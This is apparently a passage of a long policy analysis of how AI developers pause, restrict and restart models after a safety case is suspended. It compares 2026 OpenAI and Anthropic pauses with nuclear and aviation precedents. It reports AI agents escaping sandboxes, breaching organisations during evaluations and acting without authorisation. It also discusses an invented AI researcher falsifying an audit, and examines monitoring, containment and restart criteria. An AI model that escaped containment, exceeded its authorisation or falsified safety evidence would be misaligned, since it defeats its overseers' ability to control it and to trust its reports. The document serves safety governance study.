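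OpenAI's October statement attributes the wider pause only to the incident of 20 September, but the company may also have felt pressure to act once other incidents were public. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported for the Associated Press that OpenAI announced the pause on 25 September, hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites during the summer. In one case, agents found information that the Securities and Exchange Commission had made public and posted it elsewhere without being told to.

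During the pause, OpenAI assigned teams of agents, run by its strongest cyber models, to attack its research environments. According to ANI, the agents broke out of their sandboxes and reached other systems and the live internet by exploiting misconfigured services and previously unknown software flaws. They could also exchange messages with agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from them. OpenAI fixed the faults, tightened its network restrictions and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems.

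OpenAI resumed frontier RL training and internal use of the models on 1 October. It said its agents had found no route to the internet that they could "trivially exploit while concealing their activity" from its monitors. This does not rule out escape by a difficult route, or by an easy one that the monitors would notice. In the second case, safety depends on the monitors and on how quickly people respond. The finding also depends on how thoroughly the AI agents searched.

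ANI reports that the restart came 11 days after the pause began, counting from the incident. But if Condon is right about when OpenAI decided on the wider pause, most of the affected work stopped for about six days. Either period is short for finding, fixing and retesting faults across a large research system, though AI agents can search for faults much faster than people.

OpenAI says training was already barred from internet access when the model got round the restriction, though some headlines present the restriction as a condition of the restart. As a result of the pause, OpenAI strengthened the containment around the offline training environment, set its own agents to attack that containment continuously, and decided to make such testing part of the safety cases for future training. The restriction has no end date. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier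 model training* reports that it will last until better safeguards justify wider access, and that OpenAI has not said what those safeguards would be.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

While training was paused, OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026). In the company's internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. In November, OpenAI cited the model as an example of one it holds back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards.

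This decision was much easier than withdrawing a model in use, because no customer depended on GPT-6.1 Astra and OpenAI could keep selling its predecessor. Trusted tests had also found a fault, which is a clearer reason to stop than losing trust in a test the model had passed.

The decision still has some bearing on a suspended safety case. If OpenAI had later found that an AI researcher falsified a favourable result for the same model, it would have been back where it was before testing. For an unreleased model, that means continuing to wait, but for a model already on sale, the same loss of evidence would mean taking it away from people who use it.

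### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Developers withdrew released models from all users only once, after a government order. On 12 June the US government, citing national security, barred all foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign-born staff, so the company disabled both models for all users, according to *Anthropic's Mythos Successor Is Ready, But Washington Still Holds The Switch*.

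Officials had pointed to a method for bypassing Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon, one of Anthropic's investors, had reportedly warned officials that Amazon researchers had used the model to obtain information ready for use in an attack. Anthropic reviewed the government's demonstration and said the bypass was narrow. It warned that applying the same standard to every developer would stop new model launches across the industry.

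The two sides disagreed about how much one failed safeguard should count. Anthropic's position is close to the argument for continuing to operate on the surviving evidence, since a narrow flaw might leave the rest of a safety case intact. The government did not accept that the flaw was minor, and it could act without showing that the whole case had failed.

Mowshowitz doubted that any fix would satisfy the order. In *AI #173*, written on the seventh day of the withdrawal, he argued that nobody can separate offensive from defensive hacking skill as finely as the government seemed to want. An attacker can ask for the kind of help that a defender needs. He saw only two ways to prevent people from getting round Fable's filters on such requests. Anthropic could stop filtering them, which would leave nothing to get round, or remove much of the model's ability to write code.

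If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic could meet the condition for restoring the model only by making it much less useful. A regulator who orders an interim halt should be able to name some evidence the developer could produce that would end it. An official could answer that a dangerous flaw doesn't become acceptable because it is hard to fix, but that is a reason to withdraw a model permanently. The withdrawal turned out to be temporary. On that seventh day, Mowshowitz put the chance that it would end by 1 July at slightly under 50%.

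### Anthropic's summer pause

Anthropic then decided on its own to halt external cyber evaluations, which test how well a model can hack, from 23 July. A week later it disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, in incidents dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. Anthropic also paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

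The cyber evaluations had been causing harm, so halting them removed a hazard. But developers use these evaluations to learn how dangerous a model is and which safeguards it needs, so a company that stopped them for a long time would have less evidence for its next safety case.

Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to its security, reliability and privacy teams during this period. Researchers who normally work on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, also turned to safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing new features. Each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before its members could return to their old jobs.

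These criteria gave the product teams a reason to finish the repairs, much as a halt does for a whole company. But the criteria governed when people could return to their previous work, and a team could meet its security targets while the evidence about a particular model remained weak.

Axios adds that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was stopping altogether. Both companies preferred the word "pacing", which was used in the open letter "Pacing the Frontier". In it, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had asked the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow frontier development if necessary. Fortune (2026) reports that some people in the industry saw the summer's training pauses as a direct result of the letter. However, the incidents had prompted both the letter and the pauses, so it is hard to tell how much difference the letter made.

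### Anthropic's delay without an incident

Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the delay on 30 November and said that no safety or security incident, or credible concern about one, had caused it. Global News' *Anthropic looks to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself, CEO says* reports that the company will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January. Amodei said the delay had already helped staff find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in internal systems. Anthropic had also delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model and recently paused the general release of new ones.

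A delay before pretraining is less disruptive than an interruption partway through, because the company has no half-finished model to store or go back to. It also shows that a developer can postpone a major run without an accident forcing it to. This is modest evidence that competing companies would pause without outside pressure, which Greenblatt doubts, but regulators, employees and the press were all applying pressure that year.

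Anthropic also announced a trial rule under which it will wait 14 days before using a new advanced model to help build that model's successors. The aim is to slow AI systems' improvement of the next generation of AI systems. Amodei had recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days, and he said Anthropic may lengthen the period over time.

The rule addresses how one model's faults can spread to the next generation. If staff catch a dishonest model during its first two weeks, its work won't yet have entered its successor's training or safety case. But the outside review of DeepMind's scheming case took three months, and the fraud in the invented example was discovered only after the AI researcher had finished its audit. Two weeks would be long enough to catch obvious problems, but probably not a fault of that kind.

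The waiting period also differs from a completion time in a nuclear plant, which ends in a shutdown unless operators have repaired the fault. When Anthropic's 14 days run out, the model can start work, and the announcement does not require any particular finding about its safety first. The pretraining delay is closer to the nuclear approach, because Anthropic has said it will extend the delay if the work is unfinished.

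### How the pauses compare with the three answers

No developer withdrew a released model from customers during a voluntary pause. The incidents happened in research and testing, where models are newest and have the most freedom to run code, so it made sense to stop that work first. Developers also had a commercial reason to keep released models available, and the record doesn't show how much each reason mattered. A tainted audit would make the decision harder, because the lost evidence might also support the safety case for a product that millions of people use.

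OpenAI's stops of known length lasted days or weeks, whereas the South Korean reactors whose cables had falsified test results were off for about seven months. OpenAI could work faster partly because it was mostly repairing software, and engineers can check whether a particular hole in a sandbox is closed. They have no equivalent repair when an audit for deception can no longer be relied on, so the length of OpenAI's stops is a poor guide to how long revalidation would take.

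OpenAI usually restarted work under tighter restrictions than before, so several episodes in the table combine a halt with fallback safeguards.

| Episode | What stopped, and for how long | What supported the restart | Closest answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June** | All use of both models, for at least a week | Unclear; Anthropic disputed that the flaw was serious | Halt, on government orders |
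| **OpenAI's long-running model, before 20 July** | Internal use, for a period OpenAI has not given | Replays of past failures under the new monitor | Halt, then fallback safeguards |
| **OpenAI after Hugging Face, from July** | Research inference with code or internet tools, for a time that varied by workload | A separate check of each workload under stronger isolation | Halt, then fallback safeguards |
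| **Anthropic, from 23 July** | External cyber evaluations, and riskier RL environments for several weeks | Security criteria for the reassigned teams | Halt of selected activities |
| **OpenAI's RL training, August** | RL on models meant for deployment, for two weeks; the largest run, until 28 August | Tests of the research environments, and evidence from smaller runs | Halt for training; existing evidence for deployment |
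| **OpenAI, September** | The affected run from 20 September, then wider frontier work until 1 October | Attacks by AI agents, followed by repairs | Halt, then fallback safeguards |
| **GPT-6.1 Astra, from September** | Public release, still on hold in November | No restart by then | Halt before release |
| **Anthropic, November** | Pretraining, for at least six weeks; new models' work on successors, for 14 days | Progress on security for pretraining; the passage of time for new models | Precautionary halt, with no safety case suspended |

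## Whether stopping is safe, and what it costs, for deployment, training and internal use

Some activities a developer might halt are less disruptive to stop than others, and a few may be dangerous to stop. This is the first point on which the three answers differ. People who would halt everything tend to assume that a stopped system is safe, while people who would keep it running point to the harm that stopping can do.

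### Grounded aircraft and hot reactors

A safe state is a condition that people can leave a system in without adding to the risk. A parked aircraft is in a safe state because nobody has to do anything to keep it from crashing, so the 737 MAX fleet could wait 20 months for its new software. A regulator grounds a fleet by forbidding the next take-off, so no aircraft has to stop in mid-air.

A nuclear reactor still needs cooling after it shuts down, because the fuel stays radioactive and at first gives off about 6% of the heat it produced at full power. At Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, the three running reactors shut down automatically after an earthquake. A tsunami then knocked out the power for their cooling systems, and all three cores melted.

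Shutting down carries some risk too. According to the NRC's *Notices of Enforcement Discretion* (2023), a manual for its staff, a reactor is safest when either shut down or operating at power, and moving between the two can increase risk. A plant that suddenly stops supplying a strained grid may also weaken the power supply its own pumps need.

### When the NRC excuses a shutdown

Suppose a plant has seven days to repair a generator but needs eight, and a storm is threatening the grid. After the seventh day, the licence requires a shutdown, just when the plant can least rely on outside power. In such a case the NRC can issue a notice of enforcement discretion, agreeing not to enforce the requirement for a short, stated period. The operator is still breaking its licence, and the NRC can still penalise whatever mistakes led to the problem.

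The operator has to satisfy several conditions:

- It could not reasonably have avoided the problem, and there is too little time to amend the licence.
- It understands the cause well and has considered whether related equipment has the same fault.
- Its temporary precautions keep the added risk minimal. If it calculates that risk, the added probability of core damage over the period can be no more than 1 in 2 million.
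- It is very likely to finish the repair in the time it asks for. It must justify any request for more than 72 hours, and the NRC expects requests for more than five days to be rare.

In the earlier generator example, where the fault added 9 in 100,000 a year to the risk, this limit would allow about two days. The deadline still applies while the NRC considers the request, so an operator that has no answer by then must start shutting down. NRC staff check the operator's account against records or the equipment, as far as they can, and make their own estimate of the risk. If later information does not support the decision, they must withdraw the notice.

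The notices are good evidence that a mandatory halt can be more dangerous than continuing to operate. But a company with a tainted audit would struggle to qualify for a notice. It doesn't know why its AI researcher falsified results or what else the researcher affected, so it would fail the second condition. It would also have to show that stopping is unsafe, and many companies could show only that stopping is expensive.

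Even an experienced regulator can find it hard to grant exemptions consistently. In May 1994 the NRC found that its staff were using the notices inconsistently and set up a team to review the policy. A developer that granted exemptions to its own projects would have fewer checks to keep it consistent.

### Taking a model away from customers

Whether a deployed model has a safe state depends on what customers use it for. If the model is shut off, someone who uses it to plan holidays loses very little, but a clinic that uses it to pick out urgent messages from patients might miss one. An agent stopped halfway through moving a customer's records could leave them in a worse condition than if it had never started, so the company should let such tasks finish under supervision or hand them to a person. A cut-off within 35 seconds, like Control Room's, is better suited to research jobs.

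An older model can often take over, but the company needs to know which customers could not use it. Some will have built products on abilities that only the new model has, and they may not be able to switch quickly to a competitor, which may lack the computing capacity to take them on. In September 2026 OpenAI temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because demand for Astra was straining its capacity (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). The European exceptions for critical GVK medicines are a precedent for keeping a restricted service open to customers who have no alternative.

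Customers who defend computer networks have a special claim to continued access. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, cites the argument of OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that frontier AI can strengthen critical systems during a limited "defenders window" before powerful attack tools become widespread. If a developer withdrew its model for months, defenders would lose part of that window while attackers carried on with other models. This is a reason to keep serving a few vetted defenders, but not everyone. Even for defenders, the argument is weaker when the lost evidence concerned deception and sabotage, because a dishonest model could do great damage inside the networks it was supposed to protect.

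Some deployments can't be undone. If the company has published the model's weights (its numerical parameters), anyone who downloaded them can keep using the model. The company can take down its own copy and warn people, but it can no longer halt the model's use. Lehane points out that some organisations prefer open models because they can run them locally for security or sovereignty. A developer can't switch off these local copies. A safety case for releasing weights therefore has to be strong enough from the start to hold even if part of its support is later lost.

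Code the model has already written for customers also stays in use after a halt. If the company later confirms that the model sabotaged some of its work, customers will need to know which version of the model wrote which code, so the company should keep records of this during the interim period.

### Interrupting a training run

Training is safer to stop than deployment or internal use. Developers save a model's parameters at regular intervals, and the saved copy does nothing until someone loads it. When they resume training, they lose only the work done since the last save. They still have to guard the copy against theft, as they would a running model.

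The direct effect of stopping is mostly delay. OpenAI wrote in August 2026 that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". However, the chips can be used for other models. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in the week after 7 August, when the company restricted work on Astra, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models in the RL workloads it analysed fell by 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the fall. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using roughly a quarter of the total, and that the total fell by only about 2%.

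Moving computing power and researchers to other work makes halting a single run cheaper than it first appears, but it also makes the halt less effective. The researchers may move to models whose safety cases depend on the same discredited source, and a company that can keep its chips busy elsewhere is under less pressure to finish the revalidation. A developer that wants to avoid both problems should find out which other safety cases rely on that source before it reassigns the computing power.

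Other projects are unlikely to substitute fully for halted work on the next flagship model. Amodei has acknowledged that Anthropic's smaller research projects continued during its pretraining delay. *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) reports that these projects will make up for only some of the lost time.

### Switching off the company's own helpers

Internal use is more like the reactor. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was getting 3.1 days of work from AI agents for every day of human work, counting a day as eight hours. OpenAI also found that the use of agents to monitor runs and provide technical help had grown notably since January. Meanwhile, the human alternatives shrank, as fewer researchers came to the office hours where colleagues used to help them fix their experiments, and one team stopped holding them.

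If a company that worked this way switched off its agents overnight, some training runs would lose their monitoring, and staff would have fewer colleagues ready to help. A model that looks for security holes or intruders may also be protecting the halted model's saved parameters. People are still involved in the work. At OpenAI, they intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

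Internal models are dangerous because of the same access that makes them useful. OpenAI counted internal deployment among its highest-risk workloads because it can combine advanced capabilities with tools, sensitive systems and networks. Outsiders see little of this internal use. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that developers' safety frameworks sometimes lack independent audits and clear decision authority.

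To decide whether a suspended model should keep a protective job, the company can compare two expected harms. Let *L* be the harm it expects if it removes the model and leaves a gap in its defences, *M* the harm an unsafe model would do if it stayed in the job, and *p* the chance that the model is unsafe. Keeping the model is the better choice only if:

*p × M < L*, or equivalently *p < L ÷ M*

If sabotage would do 20 times as much harm as the gap left by removing the model, the company should keep the model only when the chance that it is unsafe is below 5%. In the earlier calculation, that chance was 9.1% after the safety case lost two of its three supports, or 16.7% after correcting for the fraud, so the company should remove the model. If engineers restrict it to reading logs and raising alerts, sabotage might do only five times as much harm as the gap. The threshold would then rise to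 20%, and the company could keep the model until someone replaces it.

These inputs are guesses, but the calculation shows why a protective job's usefulness isn't enough to decide whether the model should keep doing it. It also shows that narrowing the model's access can change that decision before anyone learns more about the model.

Developers already have partial versions of such a restriction. Anthropic limited internal use of one model while testing continued, according to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*. Lehane describes an alignment evaluation that Astra had to pass before wider internal deployment. Both apply before staff come to depend on a model. For a model already in use, the company needs a list of the model's protective tasks and a replacement for each, drawn up before any safety case fails.

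### Running a suspended model in order to test it

A complete halt would also make the suspension permanent, because revalidation requires repeating the audit, and someone has to run the model to do that. Aviation handles a similar problem with a narrow exemption called the special flight permit.

Under US law, the FAA may issue a special flight permit for an aircraft that may not meet the airworthiness requirements but is "capable of safe flight" (eCFR, *Special flight permits*). The main permitted purposes are flying to a repair base or a place of storage, delivery or export, testing newly built aircraft, and escaping from danger. Ordinary commercial service is not among them. The applicant must state the flight's purpose, route and crew, how the aircraft falls short of the requirements, and any restrictions it needs (Code of Federal Regulations, 2012). Before issuing the permit, an FAA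 inspector may examine the aircraft or require a qualified mechanic or repair station to do so, and the result goes into the aircraft's records (*Plane Sense Chapter 7. Special Flight Permits*, 2012).

Perhaps the most common reason for a permit is that the aircraft has had no annual inspection in the past 12 months, according to the magazine Flying. Such an aircraft closely resembles a model with a suspended safety case. Nobody has found a fault in the aircraft, but the assurance that it is safe has lapsed, and the owner may have to fly it somewhere to be inspected.

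An equivalent permit for an AI model would need at least these limits:

- **Purpose.** The permit covers named revalidation tests, and no work for customers or products.
- **Place.** The model runs in a closed environment that people have checked without relying on the discredited source.
- **People.** Named staff run the tests. The discredited source has no part in designing, running or scoring them.
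- **Known gaps.** The application lists every claim that has lost its support, and the precautions assume that those claims are false.
- **End.** The permit expires after a set number of runs or on a set date, and staff keep the full logs where the model can't alter them.

The fourth limit matters most, because a model is harder to inspect beforehand than an aircraft. A mechanic can inspect a light aircraft and judge that it will survive a short flight, but a company tests a model partly to find out whether it will behave during the test. Both the attack on Hugging Face and Anthropic's three breaches began in evaluations. The containment therefore has to hold even for the worst model that a falsified audit could have concealed.

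Developers may also be tempted to interpret the exemption too broadly. Anthropic waits 14 days before a new model works on its successors, but exempts alignment, security and safety work. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical essay from Tech Trenches, objects that the company itself decides which work qualifies. A training run meant to gather evidence about alignment may also make the model more capable. A testing permit could avoid most of this ambiguity by forbidding any change to the model's parameters. If the tests found a fault that only further training could fix, the company would have to apply for separate permission.

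### Whether a lone pause helps competitors

The strongest objection to halting training is that a developer that stops alone may lose its lead to a less careful one, and the world could end up with a more dangerous model than the one it stopped training. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that not building AI "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers" or deprives people of its benefits, though he also thinks building it too fast is reckless. In his second essay, which Lifland (2026) quotes in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely.

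Developers say their caution has set them back against competitors. Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI's September pause put the company at a real competitive disadvantage, and that they had to decide on it without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards, according to Infobae's *OpenAI sobre la superinteligencia* (2026). Amodei wrote in October that holding back Anthropic's Mythos model from February to June had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Tech Trenches, which quotes him, also cites a warning in Anthropic's share prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors".

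These statements are plausible, but nobody outside the companies can check the amounts, and both companies want laws or common standards that would bind their rivals too. The prospectus is somewhat better evidence, since a false statement to investors carries legal risk.

The longer a halt lasts, the more of its lead a developer loses. Amodei considers a six-week delay substantial because leading US developers are often only a few months apart and Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind, as Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. On those figures, a six-week halt would use up about 12% to 23% of the lead over China, and an 11-day halt 3% to 6%. But a revalidation as long as the three-month review of DeepMind's scheming case could use up a company's whole lead over its nearest American rival.

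The argument about authoritarian states is weaker than it looks when one company halts, because its American competitors carry on and the national lead may hardly change. Even a general US slowdown might shrink that lead less than people expect. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American work closely. If US companies delayed releasing models, their Chinese rivals would have less to learn from, so the gap might stay the same. Limits on computing power or automated research would probably reduce the lead without eliminating it. This is one analysis of an untested policy.

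Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Amodei that the US can't simply stop while China continues. But he thinks Amodei hasn't shown that a Chinese lead would be as dangerous as he claims, since a slightly better model does not automatically bring military domination. Lifland goes further and would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the US is serious about an agreement. If negotiations failed and China seemed set on racing, he would resume as slowly as the US could without losing.

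If a single company with a suspended safety case really is more careful than its rivals, its absence from the frontier could make the world less safe. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate, and on that view Anthropic's lead protects people much less. A company that has just found that its AI researcher falsified results also has weak grounds for claiming that its models are safer than its rivals'.

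The competition argument can also be self-defeating. According to the newsletter The Rundown AI, OpenAI's framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protections. If every developer reasoned this way, the least careful one would set the standard for all of them. In September Altman told staff that OpenAI might slow down in coordination with rivals, but Siddiqui reports that the rivals might not agree. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said that he expects and hopes for voluntary slowdowns until shared safety standards exist (Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges ‘Extreme Caution’ With Pace of AI* (2026)).

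Competition is at most a reason to keep a training halt short and to assign enough people to finish the revalidation quickly. It is a much weaker reason to keep the model deployed, since withdrawing a product mainly costs the company revenue and doesn't necessarily slow its research. Competition also has no bearing on whether the model is safe, so it can't replace any of the lost evidence.

### The answer for the invented example

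In the invented example, the red-teaming alone can't justify running the model as before. Suppose also that the model's weights are private and most customers could manage with last year's model. Staff use the current model for general work, and it also scans the company's network for intruders.

The company should save and stop the training run on the day it suspends the safety case, because this is safe and the company loses little at first. It should end general internal use the same day. Customers can move to last year's model over several days, once staff have checked who produced the evidence for that model's safety. The network scanner should lose every permission except reading logs and raising alerts, and it should stop altogether once people or another tool can take over. A testing permit would let staff begin repeating the audit immediately.

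| Activity | Answer on these facts | Facts that would make it stricter | Facts that would make it more lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Deployment** | Replace the current model with last year's. | The AI researcher also audited last year's model. The company would then need a simpler fallback, or would have to halt the service. | The red team tested thoroughly for deception, and its findings meet the launch standard alone. Or some customers critically need the current model and have no substitute, in which case they keep a restricted version for a fixed time. |
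| **Training** | Save the model and halt the run. | The AI researcher graded answers during the run. The company would then have to return to a version saved before the grading began. | People have independently shown that the containment and monitoring for the run are sound, and its safety case never relied on the audit. |
| **Internal use** | Halt general use. Keep the scanner briefly with reduced access, and allow permitted tests. | The model can change its own monitor or logs, or another tool can already do the scanning. The company should then stop the scanner at once. | Removing the scanner would leave a serious gap, and engineers have confirmed that it can't do anything except read and report. The company can then keep it until a replacement is ready. |

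If the company had published the weights, the deployment row would no longer apply to the copies that other people hold. The company could still halt its own service, training and internal use, but it could help outside users most by promptly telling them which safety claims were no longer supported.

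## Who decides, and what ends the interim period

People who favour a halt tend to distrust temporary arrangements because they expect a company to keep extending its fallback safeguards until everyone forgets the missing audit. Defenders of fallbacks reply that an enforced deadline prevents this. A halt can end too early, because the company may restart as soon as the delay becomes too expensive. Whether the company halts or relies on fallbacks, somebody has to decide when the interim period is over, and by what standard.

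### The complaint about OpenAI's July restart

In August 2026 a critic on the Alignment Forum objected that OpenAI had restored access to its long-running model after judging the new safeguards against a standard it had never published. OpenAI could therefore follow its own process and outsiders would still learn nothing about whether the model was safe. The critic also called the rule for a Critical-level halt circular. It allows development to resume once OpenAI has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, which OpenAI had not published.

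In a long literature search done with Anthropic's Claude, the critic covered developers' policies, METR's comparison of them, research on safety cases and the EU Code. The critic found many thresholds for when to act but almost nothing on what must be true before work resumes. The main exception was five security levels from the research organisation RAND, which concern only how well a company protects a model's weights from theft.

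Calling the rule "circular" is slightly too strong. It refers to a standard that hasn't been written yet, and if OpenAI writes it during the halt, the people who want to restart will also be setting the conditions for restarting. The word "specified" is also weak because, read literally, a written plan would satisfy it.

OpenAI has since filled part of the gap. On 18 August, 11 days after deciding that Astra might be at the Critical level, it published new requirements for isolating and monitoring research workloads. The requirements specify which protections must be in place, but mostly not how well those protections must work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company set higher standards for the training environment of its largest runs while those runs were on hold. The critic had asked OpenAI to publish its criteria before it needed them, but OpenAI did not do so for that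 halt.

*Path to Astra* contains the kind of figures that were missing in July. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to get round its cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face incident, with the production safeguards off, Sol tried to break into the surrounding systems in 56% of tests and Astra in none. Astra did much better than Sol, but that doesn't establish that it is good enough. OpenAI gave no pass mark, so nobody outside the company can tell whether it would have released Astra with a refusal rate of 80%.

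OpenAI did not explain its October restart until about three weeks later, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). It said its agents had found no easy and concealed route to the internet. This would have been a reasonable criterion for restarting if OpenAI had published it before running the tests.

OpenAI's more recent proposal for industry-wide thresholds is a little more specific. According to the Greek news site InfoCom, OpenAI suggests the criteria for passing the first threshold should focus on whether people can monitor the model. The thresholds would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that perplexity scores are hard to compare between laboratories, and outsiders can't verify the scores OpenAI has published because they come from its internal code.

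Reviewers still need some discretion, so a published list of restart criteria should be a minimum that they can add to. While testing its containment before the October restart, OpenAI found an exploitable flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying fault in February without knowing that it was a security problem, and had not released a new version at the time. A list of criteria written in advance would probably not have mentioned Brotli.

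### A higher bar for restarting

*Coordinated pausing* (Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, 2023) comes closest to a general rule. It proposes that a developer whose model fails tests for dangerous capabilities should pause some of its research and development and notify other developers, who would pause related work too. They would resume only after reaching a safety threshold, and the requirements for resuming are stricter than those for pausing.

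A thermostat uses a similar gap. It might turn the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21, because a single threshold would make it switch on and off repeatedly whenever the room was close to that temperature.

Test results also vary by chance. Suppose the company in the invented example stops the model whenever its monitor catches fewer than 95% of planted violations, and the monitor's true catch rate is exactly 95%. In a test with 300 planted violations, the monitor would score 95% or higher slightly more than half the time, so the company could stop the model on Monday, retest on Tuesday and restart it without repairing anything. If a restart requires a score of 98%, the unrepaired monitor has less than a 1% chance of passing.

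The company also has to limit the number of attempts. With a bar of 95%, two attempts would give the unrepaired monitor about an 80% chance of passing at least once. Even with a bar of 98%, ten attempts would give it about a 6% chance.

Because of this gap, a monitor that catches 96% of violations is allowed to keep running but not to restart after a halt. The stricter standard for restarting is defensible, because a company that has just been wrong about its system has reason to want a wider margin. But it also makes every halt harder to end, which gives staff another reason not to report a problem.

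Alaga and Schuett had failed tests in mind, but a safety case can be suspended without the model failing any. The higher bar for restarting then has to apply to the whole safety case. In the earlier calculation, the company launched the model under a rule that the chance of it being unsafe could be at most 1%. If the company replaced only the monitor's tests and ignored the fraud, its estimate would be 0.99%, which meets the launch limit but would fail a restart limit of 0.5%. If it replaced both the audit and the monitor's tests, and counted the fraud as evidence against the model, the estimate would be 0.2%, well within the stricter limit. The scheme does not supply these numbers. According to the Alignment Forum critic, Alaga and Schuett also don't specify which precautions would be adequate for a particular capability.

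### Planning the restart in advance

O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment Corrections*, set out a plan for restricting or withdrawing a model after release. They based it on the US government's guide to handling computer security incidents. It has four stages:

1. **Preparation.** The developer works out how its model could contribute to a catastrophe, decides what will trigger a response, arranges fallbacks for customers and writes a plan with named roles.
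2. **Monitoring and analysis.** Staff keep testing the released model and collect data on incidents and misuse.
3. **Execution.** Staff judge how serious an incident is, alert the people who need to know, restrict or withdraw the model, and move customers to the fallbacks.
4. **Recovery and follow-up.** The developer restores service safely, informs customers and outside parties, and investigates the root cause.

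Some triggers can be automatic, which suits fast failures and commitments that a developer might later be tempted to break. Others need human judgement. The framework mainly covers incidents and new threats, but a developer could add a trigger for discovering that a source of safety evidence is unreliable. The developer could then list in advance the claims that depend on each source.

In one of the paper's imaginary cases, another developer's model leaks and people use it to write attacks that defeat a company's filters. The company considers keeping the service open to trusted customers, but decides that attackers could hack into those accounts, so it withdraws the model completely. It gives priority to safety-critical customers, moving them to weaker systems or human operators. It then trains its defences against the leaked model, tests them and restores service.

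The company in that case decides for itself whether its tests are good enough, and outside certification is optional. That might be acceptable after an attack by strangers, but a company that launched on a falsified audit has shown that it can misjudge its own evidence. Elsewhere, O'Brien and colleagues list a stricter option that better suits such a company, a moratorium on redeployment until an independent review approves it.

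Companies may become less willing to withdraw models as more customers build on them. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew its Galactica model after three days, before many customers depended on either. The same reluctance would grow during an interim period, since customers who adopt a restricted service will object when that service ends.

### Who may stop and who may restart

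O'Brien and colleagues recommend giving the whole process one clear owner, such as a security operations centre. A single owner can stop a model quickly. Speed matters more here than being right every time, because a mistaken stop usually causes a delay of hours or days. Restarting a model by mistake could do much more harm, so it makes sense to require several people to agree to a restart.

*On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a post on LessWrong, proposes requiring four groups to all sign off before a risky deployment, or before development continues past a checkpoint. Each group could also call an emergency halt. OpenAI's September guidelines give senior leaders similar vetoes, but only OpenAI employees hold them.

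| Who decides | Advantage | Weakness | Suitable role |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The developer's managers** | They know the system and can act within minutes. | They lose money and time while it is stopped. | Stop the model, and propose a restart. |
| **The board** | It can overrule executives. | It relies on those executives for information. | Approve restarts and extensions. |
| **An outside reviewer** | It has no product to launch. | The developer controls its access. | Check the evidence, with the power to refuse. |
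| **A regulator** | It can compel an unwilling company. | It may be slow and have few staff who understand the model. | Enforce deadlines, and decide the most dangerous cases. |

Outside reviewers currently have more access than authority. The Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that in September Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, badges and company laptops, and that Sam Altman said OpenAI would follow. Such access can help reviewers discover a great deal, but the commitment does not by itself let them refuse a restart. For example, OpenAI resumed frontier training before METR and Redwood had verified its fixes to the monitoring system. If the restart had required their approval, OpenAI would have had a strong reason to arrange the verification first.

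A board works best as a check on extensions. It meets too rarely to run an investigation, but it can ask why the work promised a month ago is unfinished. A regulator is better placed to decide when the company disagrees with the halt, or when a mistake could be catastrophic for people who never agreed to the risk. The powers described earlier mostly let a regulator restrict a model, so it also needs a procedure for lifting the restriction.

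Common criteria would make a regulator's job easier. Lehane writes that OpenAI wants Congress to adopt mandatory national rules based on capability. Mowshowitz reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. That body could write one set of restart criteria for all developers, so that no company gained by choosing an easier test. Its members would still share an interest in restarting quickly, so outsiders should have a say in the criteria.

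### The team that relied on the evidence

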